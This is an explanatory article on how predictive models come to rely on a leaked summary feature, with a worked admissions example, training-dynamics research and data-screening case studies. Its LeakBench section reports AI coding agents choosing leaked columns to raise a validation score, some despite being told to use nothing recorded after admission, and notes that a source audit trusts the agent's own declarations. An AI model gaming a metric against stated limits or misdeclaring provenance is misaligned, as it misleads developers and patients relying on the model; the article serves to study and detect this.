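# Detecting when a model relies on a single leaked summary feature

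## What a leaked summary feature is, and when relying on it is a fault

A predictive model uses a description of a case to guess something its user does not yet know, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within a month or whether a college will admit an applicant. Sometimes one entry in the description nearly gives the answer, such as a code that a clerk entered in a hospital record at discharge, or a reader's overall score on an application. A model can then do very well by copying that entry and ignoring the rest of the case. Such an entry is a leaked summary feature. The rest of the input, which the designers meant the model to use, is the underlying evidence.

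### Features, labels and held-out data

In a typical data set, each row is a case and each column is a feature, such as an age, a blood pressure, a grade, or a paragraph of text. Another column holds the label, the outcome the model has to predict. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels of past cases as closely as possible. A large language model can also predict without this training, when a user pastes a case into the prompt and asks for the outcome.

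A flexible model can memorise its training cases, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new cases. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training and score the model on these held-out data. One common score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case in which the outcome occurred above a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

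Prediction time is the moment when the model must give its answer in real use. People fill in the columns of a historical record at many different times, some well after the model would have had to answer, and a finished spreadsheet seldom shows which columns were filled in late.

Practitioners call the resulting error leakage. In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman and colleagues (2012) defined it as introducing information about the target (their word for the label) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". They wrote after disputes over several public data-mining competitions and explained the difficult cases by asking what the modeller was trying to achieve. In their view, nobody can judge whether information is legitimate until the goal is stated.

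Leakage is common in machine-learning-based science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 earlier reviews from 17 scientific fields and counted 294 papers affected by leakage. They call this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals do not show how common leaked summaries are, because most entries on the list concern other mistakes, such as having no separate test set or putting the same patient's data into both training and test sets. Only seven of the list's 41 reviews mention illegitimate features, the category that includes leaked summaries.

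Testing on held-out data does not expose the leak, because the held-out rows contain the leaked column too. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticised a model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year. Its developers had followed good practice by testing it on unseen data from the following year, where it scored very highly. But, as Kapoor and Narayanan explain, its inputs included drugs for high blood pressure. Most people who take those drugs already have the condition, in the test year as much as in the training year.

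### Three ways a summary can give the label away

Some summary features contain information that isn't available when the prediction has to be made. Suppose an airline wants to predict, when check-in opens, whether a flight will leave more than an hour late, and its records include a column for meal vouchers issued at the gate. Staff issue vouchers only when a flight is already late, so the column identifies late flights almost perfectly in past records but is empty when check-in opens. Diagnostic codes that hospitals finalise after discharge have the same defect, according to *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. In *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, early models performed implausibly well, which alerted the researchers to a problem. They traced it to two administrative variables that postdated the outcome, removed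 them and rebuilt the models.

Checking dates does not always help. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (Upendra, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Kaufman and colleagues in which a team predicted customers' purchases from archived copies of company websites. Some archived pages mentioned products the companies had bought only later. Where no earlier version of a site survived, the team could not remove this later information.

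Other summaries leak because the label was computed from them. For example, a cookery school might give a distinction to every student whose marks for five dishes add up to 40 or more. A researcher tests whether a model can recognise distinction-level cooks from videos of them at work, but leaves the total mark in the data. The model can get a perfect score just by finding the cut-off at 40, so the score doesn't show whether it can judge cooks from the videos. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) calls this feature-to-target leakage. *Label leakage unmasked* examines the same problem in autism screening, where a fixed rule turns questionnaire answers into the label and the same answers serve as inputs.

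Deleting the total may not be enough. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) separates features in the disease's diagnostic criteria from features outside the criteria that are redundant with one of them. In the cookery school, a column that converts the total into a percentage would be redundant in this way, and the five separate marks taken together would be nearly redundant too.

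A summary can also record another judge's verdict on the same case. Say a magazine runs a short-story prize and wants a model to pick out strong entries from their text. Each entry's record includes a first reader's mark out of ten, which the jury saw before it chose the winners. The mark may predict the winners because the reader and the jury responded to the same qualities in the story, or because the jury deferred to the reader. The records don't show which happened, but the mark is evidence about the story only in the first case.

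A verdict can be an action as well as a rating. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may start antibiotics before anyone records the diagnosis. The prescription then reveals the label even though it is dated earlier, as *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out. According to *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, the commercial sepsis tool from the health-records company Epic took antibiotics as an input.

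Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well models could predict outcomes from such traces. They used administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions, without the full medical record. When the inputs included first-day charges, which reflect what clinicians had chosen to order, the models reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. These figures are close to published results from full electronic records. The charges carry some real information about illness, since sicker patients incur different charges, and the result leaves open what the full-record models were using. Still, it shows that a model with a respectable score may be relying mostly on what the staff had already concluded.

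### A leak in the data and reliance in the model

A model can have access to a leak without relying on it. A leak is a property of the data, in which some column carries information about the label that it should not, while reliance is how far a model's output depends on that column. Suppose two models are trained on the short-story archive, and one ends up copying the reader's mark while the other works from the text. The leak is the same in both cases, so studying the archive can't show which model relies on it.

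A model can also rely on a feature when there is no leak. A language model giving a magazine its verdict might follow the reader's mark even in a batch where someone had assigned the marks at random. The mark would predict nothing in that batch, so a check of the data would find no leak, even though the model relied on the mark completely.

Experiments support this distinction. Upendra and colleagues at SAP added 20 columns derived from the label to 13 prediction tasks. They ran five versions of a system that predicts a new case from labelled examples supplied alongside it. The examples contained the extra columns but the new cases did not, as would happen if a feature went missing in use. The median shift in F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.06 to 0.16 depending on the version. On some tasks, the added columns reversed which of two versions looked better. The researchers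 also point out that correlation and similar measures find columns that predict the target but don't show whether the model uses them.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found that the effect of a different kind of leak, copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data, also depended on the learner. The leak inflated the AUROC of random forests, which average many decision trees, by 2.55 percentage points, and that of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, by 0.65 points. Sharma's benchmark left out columns that stand in for the label, so these figures do not carry over to leaked summaries, but they are evidence against the idea that a given leak has the same effect on every model.

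Each property therefore needs its own test. An analyst can look for a leak without a model, by comparing a column with the label and checking where the column came from. To measure reliance, the analyst has to change or remove the feature and see what happens to the model's output. The first test takes little effort and shows which features to test for reliance. Only the second can show that a particular model has adopted a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the data at hand but fails once the link between a cue and the label changes.

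### When a strong predictor is legitimate

A model can reasonably rely heavily on a summary feature if that feature is available when the prediction is needed. For example, a fruit grower who wants a model to warn of frost in one orchard would be foolish to leave out the national weather service's forecast, even though that forecast is a summary that already contains another forecaster's conclusion.

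Some papers agree that whether leakage is a fault depends on the task. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that the usual advice, a "no time machine rule" against information from the future, is too blunt for clinical models, and it gives examples of both appropriate and inappropriate leakage. In *Don't Push the Button!*, Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) note that practices that would otherwise count as leakage can be valid when a model has to predict only for a fixed set of cases known beforehand. Kapoor and Narayanan chose not to subdivide their category of illegitimate features, because judging whether a feature is legitimate takes domain knowledge and the answer varies from problem to problem.

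Relying on a feature is not a fault merely because the feature is strong, but the feature's availability in use is not enough to justify relying on it. It also matters whether the feature was made independently of the label and whether the model is meant to make its own judgment.

The first two have close counterparts in *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for appraising medical prediction models. It covers whether the predictors were available at the time of intended use. It also covers whether people assessed the predictors without knowledge of the outcome, and the outcome without use or knowledge of the predictors. The gate vouchers fail on availability. The cookery total may be available, but it fails on independence because the school used it to set the label. The jury saw the reader's mark, which is a milder failure of independence. The frost forecast passes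 both tests, since the weather service issues it before the night and the orchard's thermometer measures the temperature without using it.

Whether the model should make a fresh judgment depends on what its users want from it. A feature's availability at prediction time doesn't settle the question. Kapoor and Narayanan observe, for example, that predicting high blood pressure becomes trivial if the clinic already knows that the patient takes drugs for it. Similarly, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* argues that a model built on laboratory values that help define kidney disease can be useful for automated classification, but that its high score is no evidence that it can predict the disease early. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues hold that machine learning helps clinicians only if it adds insight beyond the next step they were likely to take anyway.

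The three failures have different consequences. A model that relies on a feature missing in use will fail, and its owners will probably notice. If the label was not independent of the feature, the model may keep working while its test score overstates how well it uses the underlying evidence. The last failure is the hardest to see, because the feature is present in use and the score may be accurate. But a magazine that wanted a second opinion on its stories would get the first reader's opinion again, and an editor who weighed the two together would count that reader twice.

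### The running example

A small admissions problem lets us compare the tests on the same numbers. A college admits half of its applicants. It wants a model to give a second opinion on each application from the evidence in the file, and its past decisions serve as labels. The label is $D=+1$ for an admitted applicant and $D=-1$ for a rejected one.

Each past application supplies two features. The first, $R$, is a reader's overall rating, $+1$ for favourable and $-1$ for unfavourable. The admissions committee had it in view when it decided, and it will be on file for future applicants too. The second, $E$, stands for everything else in the file, such as grades, essays and references, boiled down to $+1$ or $-1$. The rating is the leaked summary feature and $E$ is the underlying evidence. The rating agrees with the decision 95% of the time and the file evidence agrees 70% of the time, at the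 same rates for admitted and rejected applicants:

$$P(D=+1)=0.5,\qquad P(R=D)=0.95,\qquad P(E=D)=0.70.$$

The two features are also independent given the decision:

$$P(R,E\mid D)=P(R\mid D)\,P(E\mid D).$$

Whether the file evidence is strong or weak, 95% of admitted applicants have a favourable rating and 95% of rejected applicants have an unfavourable one. Real readers would tend to make their mistakes on applicants with misleading files, because they read the same files. The example ignores this to keep the arithmetic short.

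## Why a trained model settles on one feature

The two agreement rates in the admissions example determine the best possible prediction for every applicant. That prediction always matches the rating, so training rewards a model for copying the rating. Training can also make a model rely on an easy feature more than the statistics justify, and the usual way of choosing between models increases this reliance.

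### The best possible prediction

Half of past applicants got in, so the odds of admission start at 1 to 1. A favourable rating is 19 times as common among admitted applicants as among rejected ones (0.95/0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 19. Favourable file evidence multiplies them by 7/3 (0.70/0.30), and unfavourable values divide the odds by the same amounts. The factors simply multiply because the two features are independent given the decision. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

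$$\ln\frac{P(D=+1\mid R,E)}{P(D=-1\mid R,E)}=R\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}+E\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30}=2.944R+0.847E.$$

The best guess is "admit" when this number is positive and "reject" when it is negative.

| Rating $R$ | Evidence $E$ | Log-odds | Chance of admission | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3.79 | 97.8% | 34% |
| +1 | −1 | 2.10 | 89.1% | 16% |
| −1 | +1 | −2.10 | 10.9% | 16% |
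| −1 | −1 | −3.79 | 2.2% | 34% |

The sign of the log-odds always matches the rating. The evidence moves the chance of admission by about nine percentage points but never across 50%, so it never changes a decision. The model is right 95% of the time, the same as if it just copied the rating. Without $R$, the log-odds would be $0.847E$ and the accuracy would be 70%.

A file with more evidence could outweigh the rating. Suppose it holds several pieces of evidence, each agreeing with the decision 70% of the time and all independent given the decision. Three pieces that contradict the rating add up to 2.54 in log-odds, which is too little to outweigh it, but four add up to 3.39, which is enough. If other pieces support the rating, those against it must outnumber them by at least four. Grades, essays and references tend to be right or wrong together, so a real file would usually need a larger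 margin.

Even then the gain is small. With exactly four such pieces, the best model predicts against the rating for 2% of applicants, and its accuracy rises from 95% to 95.4%. A model using only those four pieces would reach 78%.

### When the rating already contains the evidence

Independence is generous to the file, because the reader based the rating on it. Imagine a second college whose committee looks only at the rating and departs from it at random 5% of the time. Once we know the rating, the file says nothing more about the decision:

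$$P(D\mid R,E)=P(D\mid R).$$

The best log-odds are now $2.944R$, and $E$ has a weight of zero.

The two colleges can look alike when an analyst checks one column at a time. If the evidence agrees with the rating for 72.2% of the second college's applicants, it agrees with the decision for $0.722\times0.95+0.278\times0.05$, or 70%, as before. But a model trained on the second college's records could ignore the file altogether without losing accuracy. A better training algorithm would not give that college a second opinion, because its labels contain no judgment of the file apart from the reader's.

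A model can put weight on a summary feature even when the underlying evidence would be enough without it. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) analyses a regression in which the core features determine the target exactly and the extra feature is a weighted sum of them. When several sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, a common rule is to choose the set with the smallest overall size. That rule puts weight on the summary because one modest weight there can replace larger weights on the core features.

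### Why easy features get extra weight

A language model can follow a score it was never trained on, but most research on shortcuts is about features in the training data. Gradient training starts from arbitrary weights and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the prediction error. Cases that the model already predicts well contribute little to the next step.

The admissions example shows the effect. Suppose a logistic regression of the same form as the formula above starts with both weights at zero. Every applicant then has a predicted chance of 50%, so each prediction is off by 0.5. The pull on each weight is the average error multiplied by how much more often the feature agrees with the decision than disagrees. That gives $0.5\times0.9=0.45$ for the rating and $0.5\times0.4=0.20$ for the evidence. If the rating's weight reaches 2.944 while the evidence's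 weight is still zero, the error falls to 0.05 for the 95% of applicants whose rating matches the decision and rises to 0.95 for the rest, an average of 0.095. The pull on the evidence's weight drops to 0.038, less than a fifth of what it was.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gave it a formal definition. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger leaves the fully trained model responding less to $j$:

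$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ is the trained model's response to feature $j$. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled, for a simplified, very wide network.

In the logistic regression, starvation only delays learning, because some gradient remains until the evidence reaches its proper weight of 0.847. Starvation is a bigger problem for a neural network that has to learn to read essays before it can use them, because training may stop while the gradient is still weak.

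Cases that the shortcut gets wrong can counteract this tendency. In the calculation above, the 5% of applicants whose rating was wrong account for half of the remaining error. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that, once a model has fully learned a shortcut, such cases can gain enough relative influence to overcome the bias toward it in capable models. If a leaked column matches the label in every case, the model has no such cases to learn from.

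Starvation helps explain simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to settle on the simplest feature that works. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data in which one feature allowed 95% accuracy with a single cut-off. Each of several other features allowed 100%, but only with a boundary made of several pieces. Networks trained on all the features reached about 95%. Scrambling the simple feature cut their accuracy to 50%, so they were using nothing else. Trained without the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%, so they were able to learn the more complex features.

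*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Earlier work had often conflated the two. The paper measures shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the easier feature minus the reliance of the statistically best classifier. By this measure, a model that follows a leaked rating with 95% predictivity may have no shortcut bias, because the best classifier may rely on the rating just as much. In the paper's experiments, networks could favour an easier feature with 85% predictivity over a harder one with 90%. The bias grew with the number of layers, and linear models showed little of it.

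Even a linear model can rely on a shortcut when a better feature is available. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a plain logistic regression on 1,000 cases with one column that gave the label perfectly. Another column matched the label 90% of the time but held numbers ten times as large, and 298 columns were noise. The model fitted every training case but scored below 40% on new data in which the second column was usually wrong. It relied on that column because large numbers need only a small weight to have a large effect, and it used the noise columns to memorise the training cases where the column was wrong. A rating from 0 to 100 placed beside columns of zeros and ones could have a similar advantage unless the developer rescales it.

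Puli and colleagues attribute a model's reliance on one feature to the way standard training maximises the margin, the distance between the cases and the decision boundary. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that this cannot be the only cause. In linear networks trained on clustered data, the features of the largest clusters are learned faster and keep more influence after training, even when the training method controls the margin. Experiments with larger image networks gave similar results.

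Training details also affect the bias. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that noise in the images strengthened it and small batches of training cases weakened it. Their theory assumes a core feature that is always right, but an applicant's file can be wrong.

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the harder core feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that the core feature could often be read accurately from a network's internal activity even when its outputs followed the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks also keep the shortcut in their internal activity after learning the core feature well. Finding a feature in the internal activity therefore does not prove that the model relies on it.

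### A trade-off between simplicity and fit

Gradients may not be the whole explanation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points to earlier evidence that training methods without gradients also favour simple solutions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account that doesn't depend on the path training takes. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where its predictions fall short:

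$$\text{total cost}=L(p)+N\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe model $p$, $N$ is the number of training cases, and the last term is the average number of bits needed to record a label $y$ when the model is given the input $x$. A complicated model is worth using only when there are enough cases for the bits it saves on labels to exceed the extra bits needed to describe it.

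For the first college, recording a decision takes 0.286 bits given the rating alone and 0.263 bits given the rating and the evidence, so the evidence saves 0.023 bits per applicant. Without the rating, it would save 0.119 bits. If a rule for extracting the evidence from essays and references took 1,000 bits to describe, to pick an illustrative figure, the bits saved would exceed the bits needed to describe the rule after about 8,400 applications without the rating, but only after about 43,000 with it.

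Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits whose colour also predicted the label, varying the strength and complexity of the features. The amount of data at which the theory predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the amount at which trained networks switched. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump. The researchers also note that the theory covers only models using separate sets of features. Real tasks usually mix several partly predictive features.

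In the usual shortcut problem, the easy feature is less accurate than the hard one, so training on more data eventually shifts the model towards the hard one. A leaked rating is both easier to use and more accurate than the file. Training on more applications might lead a model to use the file as well, but it does not push the model to stop using the rating.

### Choosing the model with the best score

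Developers usually train several models and keep the one that does best on held-out validation data. At the college, a model that works from the file scores about 70% and one that copies the rating scores about 95%, so developers would keep the second. A model that combines the two in the best way also scores 95%, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer it. Any model that follows the file more often scores lower, because when the two disagree, the rating matches the decision 89% of the time. Shah and colleagues chose their networks by validation accuracy after an extensive search over training settings, and they found none that used the better features.

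Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, studied models that use tabular features to predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. The algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values doesn't change which algorithm does better. On ordinary test problems, a model with all the features scored an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and a model limited to features unaffected by stretching scored 0.45. A developer looking only at these scores would have picked the first model, but on stretched problems its score fell to 0.23, while the second model's stayed at 0.45.

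### LeakBench: handing the choice to an agent

Some developers now leave the choice of features to AI agents, which write code, inspect data and build models with little supervision. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what such agents do when some columns contain information from after the prediction time. The task was to predict death in hospital. The main data set was synthetic and modelled on Chinese inpatient records, with prediction at admission. Three of its inputs were invalid: length of stay, procedures, and complications that arose after admission. Agents have the same incentive to use these three leaked columns as they would to use a single one.

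The first test used a simple program, with no language model, that added one column at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the validation AUROC. It selected every invalid column in all ten runs, adding the first at step 2.8 on average. It chose the same invalid columns when the target was AUPRC, which is more sensitive to false alarms when the outcome is rare. The team then asked four small language models running on local computers to choose the features, with two versions of the instructions. All eight combinations of model and instructions selected invalid columns.

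The code-writing agents used larger hosted models. The table shows how many of ten runs kept at least one invalid column. The September rerun covered only the first two instructions.

| Instruction to the agent | DeepSeek-chat, August | GPT-4o, August | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | GPT-6-astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUROC; no prediction time given | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
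| The same, with a warning of an audit for leakage | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Maximise AUROC, with feedback from a checking program | 0 | 0 | – | – |

In the first row, nobody had told the agents when the prediction was due, so they broke no stated rule. Bao and colleagues call this a badly specified objective and make no claim about intent. In a separate set-up with three runs per instruction, however, Claude Fable 5.1 never used the invalid columns, even after confirming that they raised the AUROC.

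The researchers warn against taking the second row as evidence that newer models follow the instruction better. The software interface and test set-up changed along with the models, and the full logs of the August runs no longer exist. With only ten runs, a result of zero is also compatible with a true rate as high as 31%.

The problem barely showed in the AUROC. On MIMIC-IV, a real data set of 430,731 admissions to one American hospital, the invalid columns raised AUROC by only 0.07 but AUPRC by 0.38. The program that adds columns also chose the invalid ones on MIMIC-IV and on records from 12 Chinese hospitals.

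The checking program traced each chosen column to its source and determined whether that information existed at prediction time. A smaller trial with a local model included three runs for each kind of feedback. Telling the agent to try again or warning it that it had failed never fixed the problem. Stating the rule about prediction time, without naming any column, fixed it in all three runs after one round. Naming the columns also worked every time and led to somewhat better models, because agents given only the rule sometimes discarded valid columns too.

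A fixed program that deleted the flagged columns and refitted the model also removed the leak, so the repair did not need a language model. When the researchers disguised the column names, a filter based on those names failed, but the check on sources still worked. That check relies on an agent's declaration of where each column came from, so a false declaration could get past it. Bao and colleagues say their main limitation is that no independent experts have yet validated the audit's rules, including the judgments about which columns are available in time.

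## Screening the data: how much of the label one column gives away

The usual way to screen for a leak is to measure how well each column predicts the label on its own. A high score is a reason to find out where the column came from.

### Scoring a single column

The most direct screen is a single-feature model, a small model trained on one column and tested on rows it has not seen. Deepchecks' *Single Feature Contribution Train Test*, a check in a software library for testing data and models, fits a decision tree to each column. It compares the tree's F1 with that of a naive model that always gives the most common label:

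$$\text{predictive power score}=\frac{F1_{\text{tree}}-F1_{\text{naive}}}{1-F1_{\text{naive}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the column is no help and 1 means it predicts the label perfectly. The check's built-in limit is 0.7.

AUROC, another common measure, is the probability that a column ranks a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. In the college's records, the rating ranks the admitted applicant higher with probability $0.95\times0.95=0.9025$ and ties the two with probability 0.095, so its AUROC is 0.95. The file evidence has an AUROC of 0.70. An early version of the loan-default benchmark described in *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026) dropped any column with an AUROC above 0.95.

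Other tools use correlation. Alteryx's *evalml.guardrails.detect_label_leakage*, part of a library that automates model building, flags columns whose correlation with the label is 0.95 or higher. In the admissions example, correlation equals the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, so it is 0.90 for the rating and 0.40 for the evidence. A later version, Alteryx's *target_leakage_data_check*, keeps the 0.95 threshold but measures mutual information by default.

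Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing a column saves when recording the label. The label here is a decision, which takes one bit to record, or 0.286 bits once the rating is known, so the rating saves 0.714 bits. Normalised mutual information divides this saving by the average of the bits needed for the column and the bits needed for the label. The rating, the evidence and the decision each need one bit, so the normalised scores are 0.71 for the rating and 0.12 for the evidence.

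Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, used a lookup score. For each value $v$ of a column $f$, the lookup guesses the label $c$ that most often goes with it, and $L(f)$ is the share of rows it gets right:

$$L(f)=\sum_{v}\frac{n_v}{N}\max_{c}\hat p(y=c\mid f=v).$$

Here $n_v$ is the number of rows with value $v$, and $N$ is the total. If 97% of rows have the same label, even a useless column scores 0.97. The corrected score removes that advantage by subtracting the share of the most common label, $p_{\text{maj}}$:

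$$L^*(f)=\frac{L(f)-p_{\text{maj}}}{1-p_{\text{maj}}}.$$

Half of the college's applicants got in, so the rating has $L^*=(0.95-0.5)/0.5=0.90$ and the evidence has $L^*=0.40$.

For columns of categories or text codes, *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) counts pure tokens, which are values that occur with only one label. The separation rate is the share of rows that have a pure token. Each of the rating's two values occurs among both admitted and rejected applicants, so its separation rate is zero.

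| Measure | Rating $R$ | File evidence $E$ | Limit used in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.70 | above 0.95 |
| Correlation | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Corrected lookup score $L^*$ | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Separation rate | 0 | 0 | – |

The rating alone determines the best prediction for every applicant, yet it is under all four limits in the table, though only just for AUROC. Deepchecks' lower limit of 0.7 would catch it. A college that ran only a default correlation check would get no warning.

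### Edge-IIoTset: two spellings of zero

Galal audited Edge-IIoTset, a widely used collection of network traffic from industrial devices, on which published models often exceed 99% accuracy at telling attacks from normal traffic. Under its data preparation instructions, researchers treat seven columns as categories. For any given packet, many of these columns describe a protocol the packet does not use, so they hold a zero as a placeholder. The collection's makers processed normal and attack traffic separately, and in four of the columns the placeholder was "0" in normal traffic and "0.0" in attacks.

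In the message topic column, for example, "0" appeared only in normal rows (23,055 of them) and "0.0" only in attack rows (133,499). The table shows the scores for two of the four columns and two of the other three, in the smaller of the collection's two prepared files (157,800 rows).

| Column | Separation rate | Accuracy from this column alone | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
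| Length of domain-name query | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9859 |
| Message topic | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9650 |
| Web request version | 0.3959 | 0.8460 | 0.1378 |
| Web referer | 0.1945 | 0.8460 | 0.0783 |

The measures give different results for the web columns. In the request-version column, 40% of rows contain pure tokens, but all of those rows are attacks, and attacks make up 84.6% of the file. A lookup would therefore predict "attack" for every row, which is no better than ignoring the column, so $L^*$ would be zero. AUROC would be about 0.73, because it does not depend on which label is more common.

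Normalised mutual information can also understate a perfect leak, because the score falls when a column contains detail beyond the label. In the larger file, with 2,219,201 rows, three columns that separated every row by label scored about 0.89, so a threshold of 0.95 would have missed them.

With the standard preparation, five of six common classifiers scored exactly 1.0000 in all fifteen test rounds on the smaller file, and the sixth averaged 0.99998. Galal then replaced both spellings with a single marker and made smaller corrections, such as removing duplicate rows. The best model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 for attacks and for normal traffic, fell to 0.950, and that of the weakest, naive Bayes, fell from 1.0000 to 0.700. Galal had included naive Bayes as a check for leakage, because a perfect score from a model too simple for the task suggests that some feature contains the answer.

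The fault is easy to miss because common data software reads "0" and "0.0" as the same number. An analyst has to load the columns as text to see it.

### DS2OS: a timestamp

Chakravorty and Elsayed screened DS2OS, a set of 357,952 records of traffic between smart devices, of which 97.2% are normal. All twelve columns had an uncorrected lookup score of at least 0.972, so that score could not distinguish the leaked column from the others. After the correction, the timestamp scored $L^*=0.998$. The attacks had taken place in consecutive blocks of time, so a record's time nearly determined its label. The four next-highest columns, which held message contents, addresses and a source identifier, scored between 0.34 and 0.50.

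The timestamp's score may be inflated. If every row has a different value, a lookup built and scored on the same rows is always right, so even random serial numbers get a perfect score. Timestamps can come close to this. *targetleak*, an open-source screening program released in 2026, avoids the problem by scoring each row with a lookup built from other rows. A column of 120 meaningless city names then scores at chance, with an AUROC of 0.50.

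Tests on held-out data give better evidence that the DS2OS timestamp leaked the label. With all twelve columns, an ensemble of decision trees had an F1 of 0.999 for attacks. Removing the timestamp lowered its F1 to 0.90, and also removing the other identifier and address columns lowered it to the low 0.8s. Medical data can have a similar fault. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes patient numbers assigned in sequence, one source after another, where one source supplied mostly positive cases and the other mostly negative ones.

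### Checking where a column came from

Deciding which columns to keep takes judgment as well as scores. Chakravorty and Elsayed removed one DS2OS address column, with an $L^*$ of 0.335, because they judged that it identified a particular record. They kept another, with an $L^*$ of 0.333, because they judged that it described how a service behaves.

Liashkov and colleagues replaced their AUROC limit with a check of whether the lender could have known each column's value when it scored the application. In loan data from the online lender Bondora, they removed 31 columns recorded after the outcome, only one of which the old limit would have caught. The other 30 together predicted default perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, while the 46 columns that passed the check reached 0.768. Those 46 included Bondora's own estimates of default risk, which are summaries but date from when it issued the loan.

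Some databases store enough history to check this for each entry. MIMIC's *The chartevents table* describes intensive-care records with one time for when staff made an observation and another, the storage time, for when they entered or validated it, along with an identifier for the caregiver who documented it. In an example from MIMIC, a nurse might chart a heart rate at 04:00 and validate it at 04:40. A model predicting at 04:15 may not have that value, but a filter on the charted time would let it through, so filtering on the storage time is safer. Few files are this complete, and *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* points out that even MIMIC has no log of changes to its diagnostic codes.

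Knowing who wrote an entry helps show whether it is independent of the label. If the reader who rated an applicant also sat on the admissions committee, the rating and the decision are partly the same judgment recorded twice. The college could check this by comparing the names on the two records.

*Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* reviewed 152 newly developed medical models. It judged that 77% used only predictors available at the intended time of use, and that 59% used an outcome defined without the predictors. For 40%, the papers did not report whether the people assessing the predictors knew the outcome.

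When an analyst suspects that a rule produced the label, a cross-table can test it. The rows show whether each case satisfies the rule, and the columns show its label. For the cookery school's rule of 40 marks for a distinction, two of the four cells are empty. Autism labels computed from questionnaire answers, the case in *Label leakage unmasked*, should give the same pattern. At the college, 1,000 past applicants would fill the cells like this:

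| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable rating | 475 | 25 |
| Unfavourable rating | 25 | 475 |

Unless the 50 exceptions are clerical errors, they mean that the committee did not simply convert ratings into decisions. But empty cells do not prove that a rule produced the label. The two spellings of zero in Edge-IIoTset also leave two cells empty, and nobody used the spelling to decide which packets were attacks.

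### Where screening fails

Screening flags some legitimate predictors. Galal acknowledges that a legitimate feature can also have pure tokens, and so relied on the fact that a placeholder's spelling has no meaning in network traffic. In its benchmark, *targetleak* flagged 3 of 628 columns in data sets presumed clean. One was mushroom odour, which separates edible from poisonous mushrooms with an AUROC of 0.987. Odour can be observed before a mushroom is eaten, so it is a legitimate input to a model.

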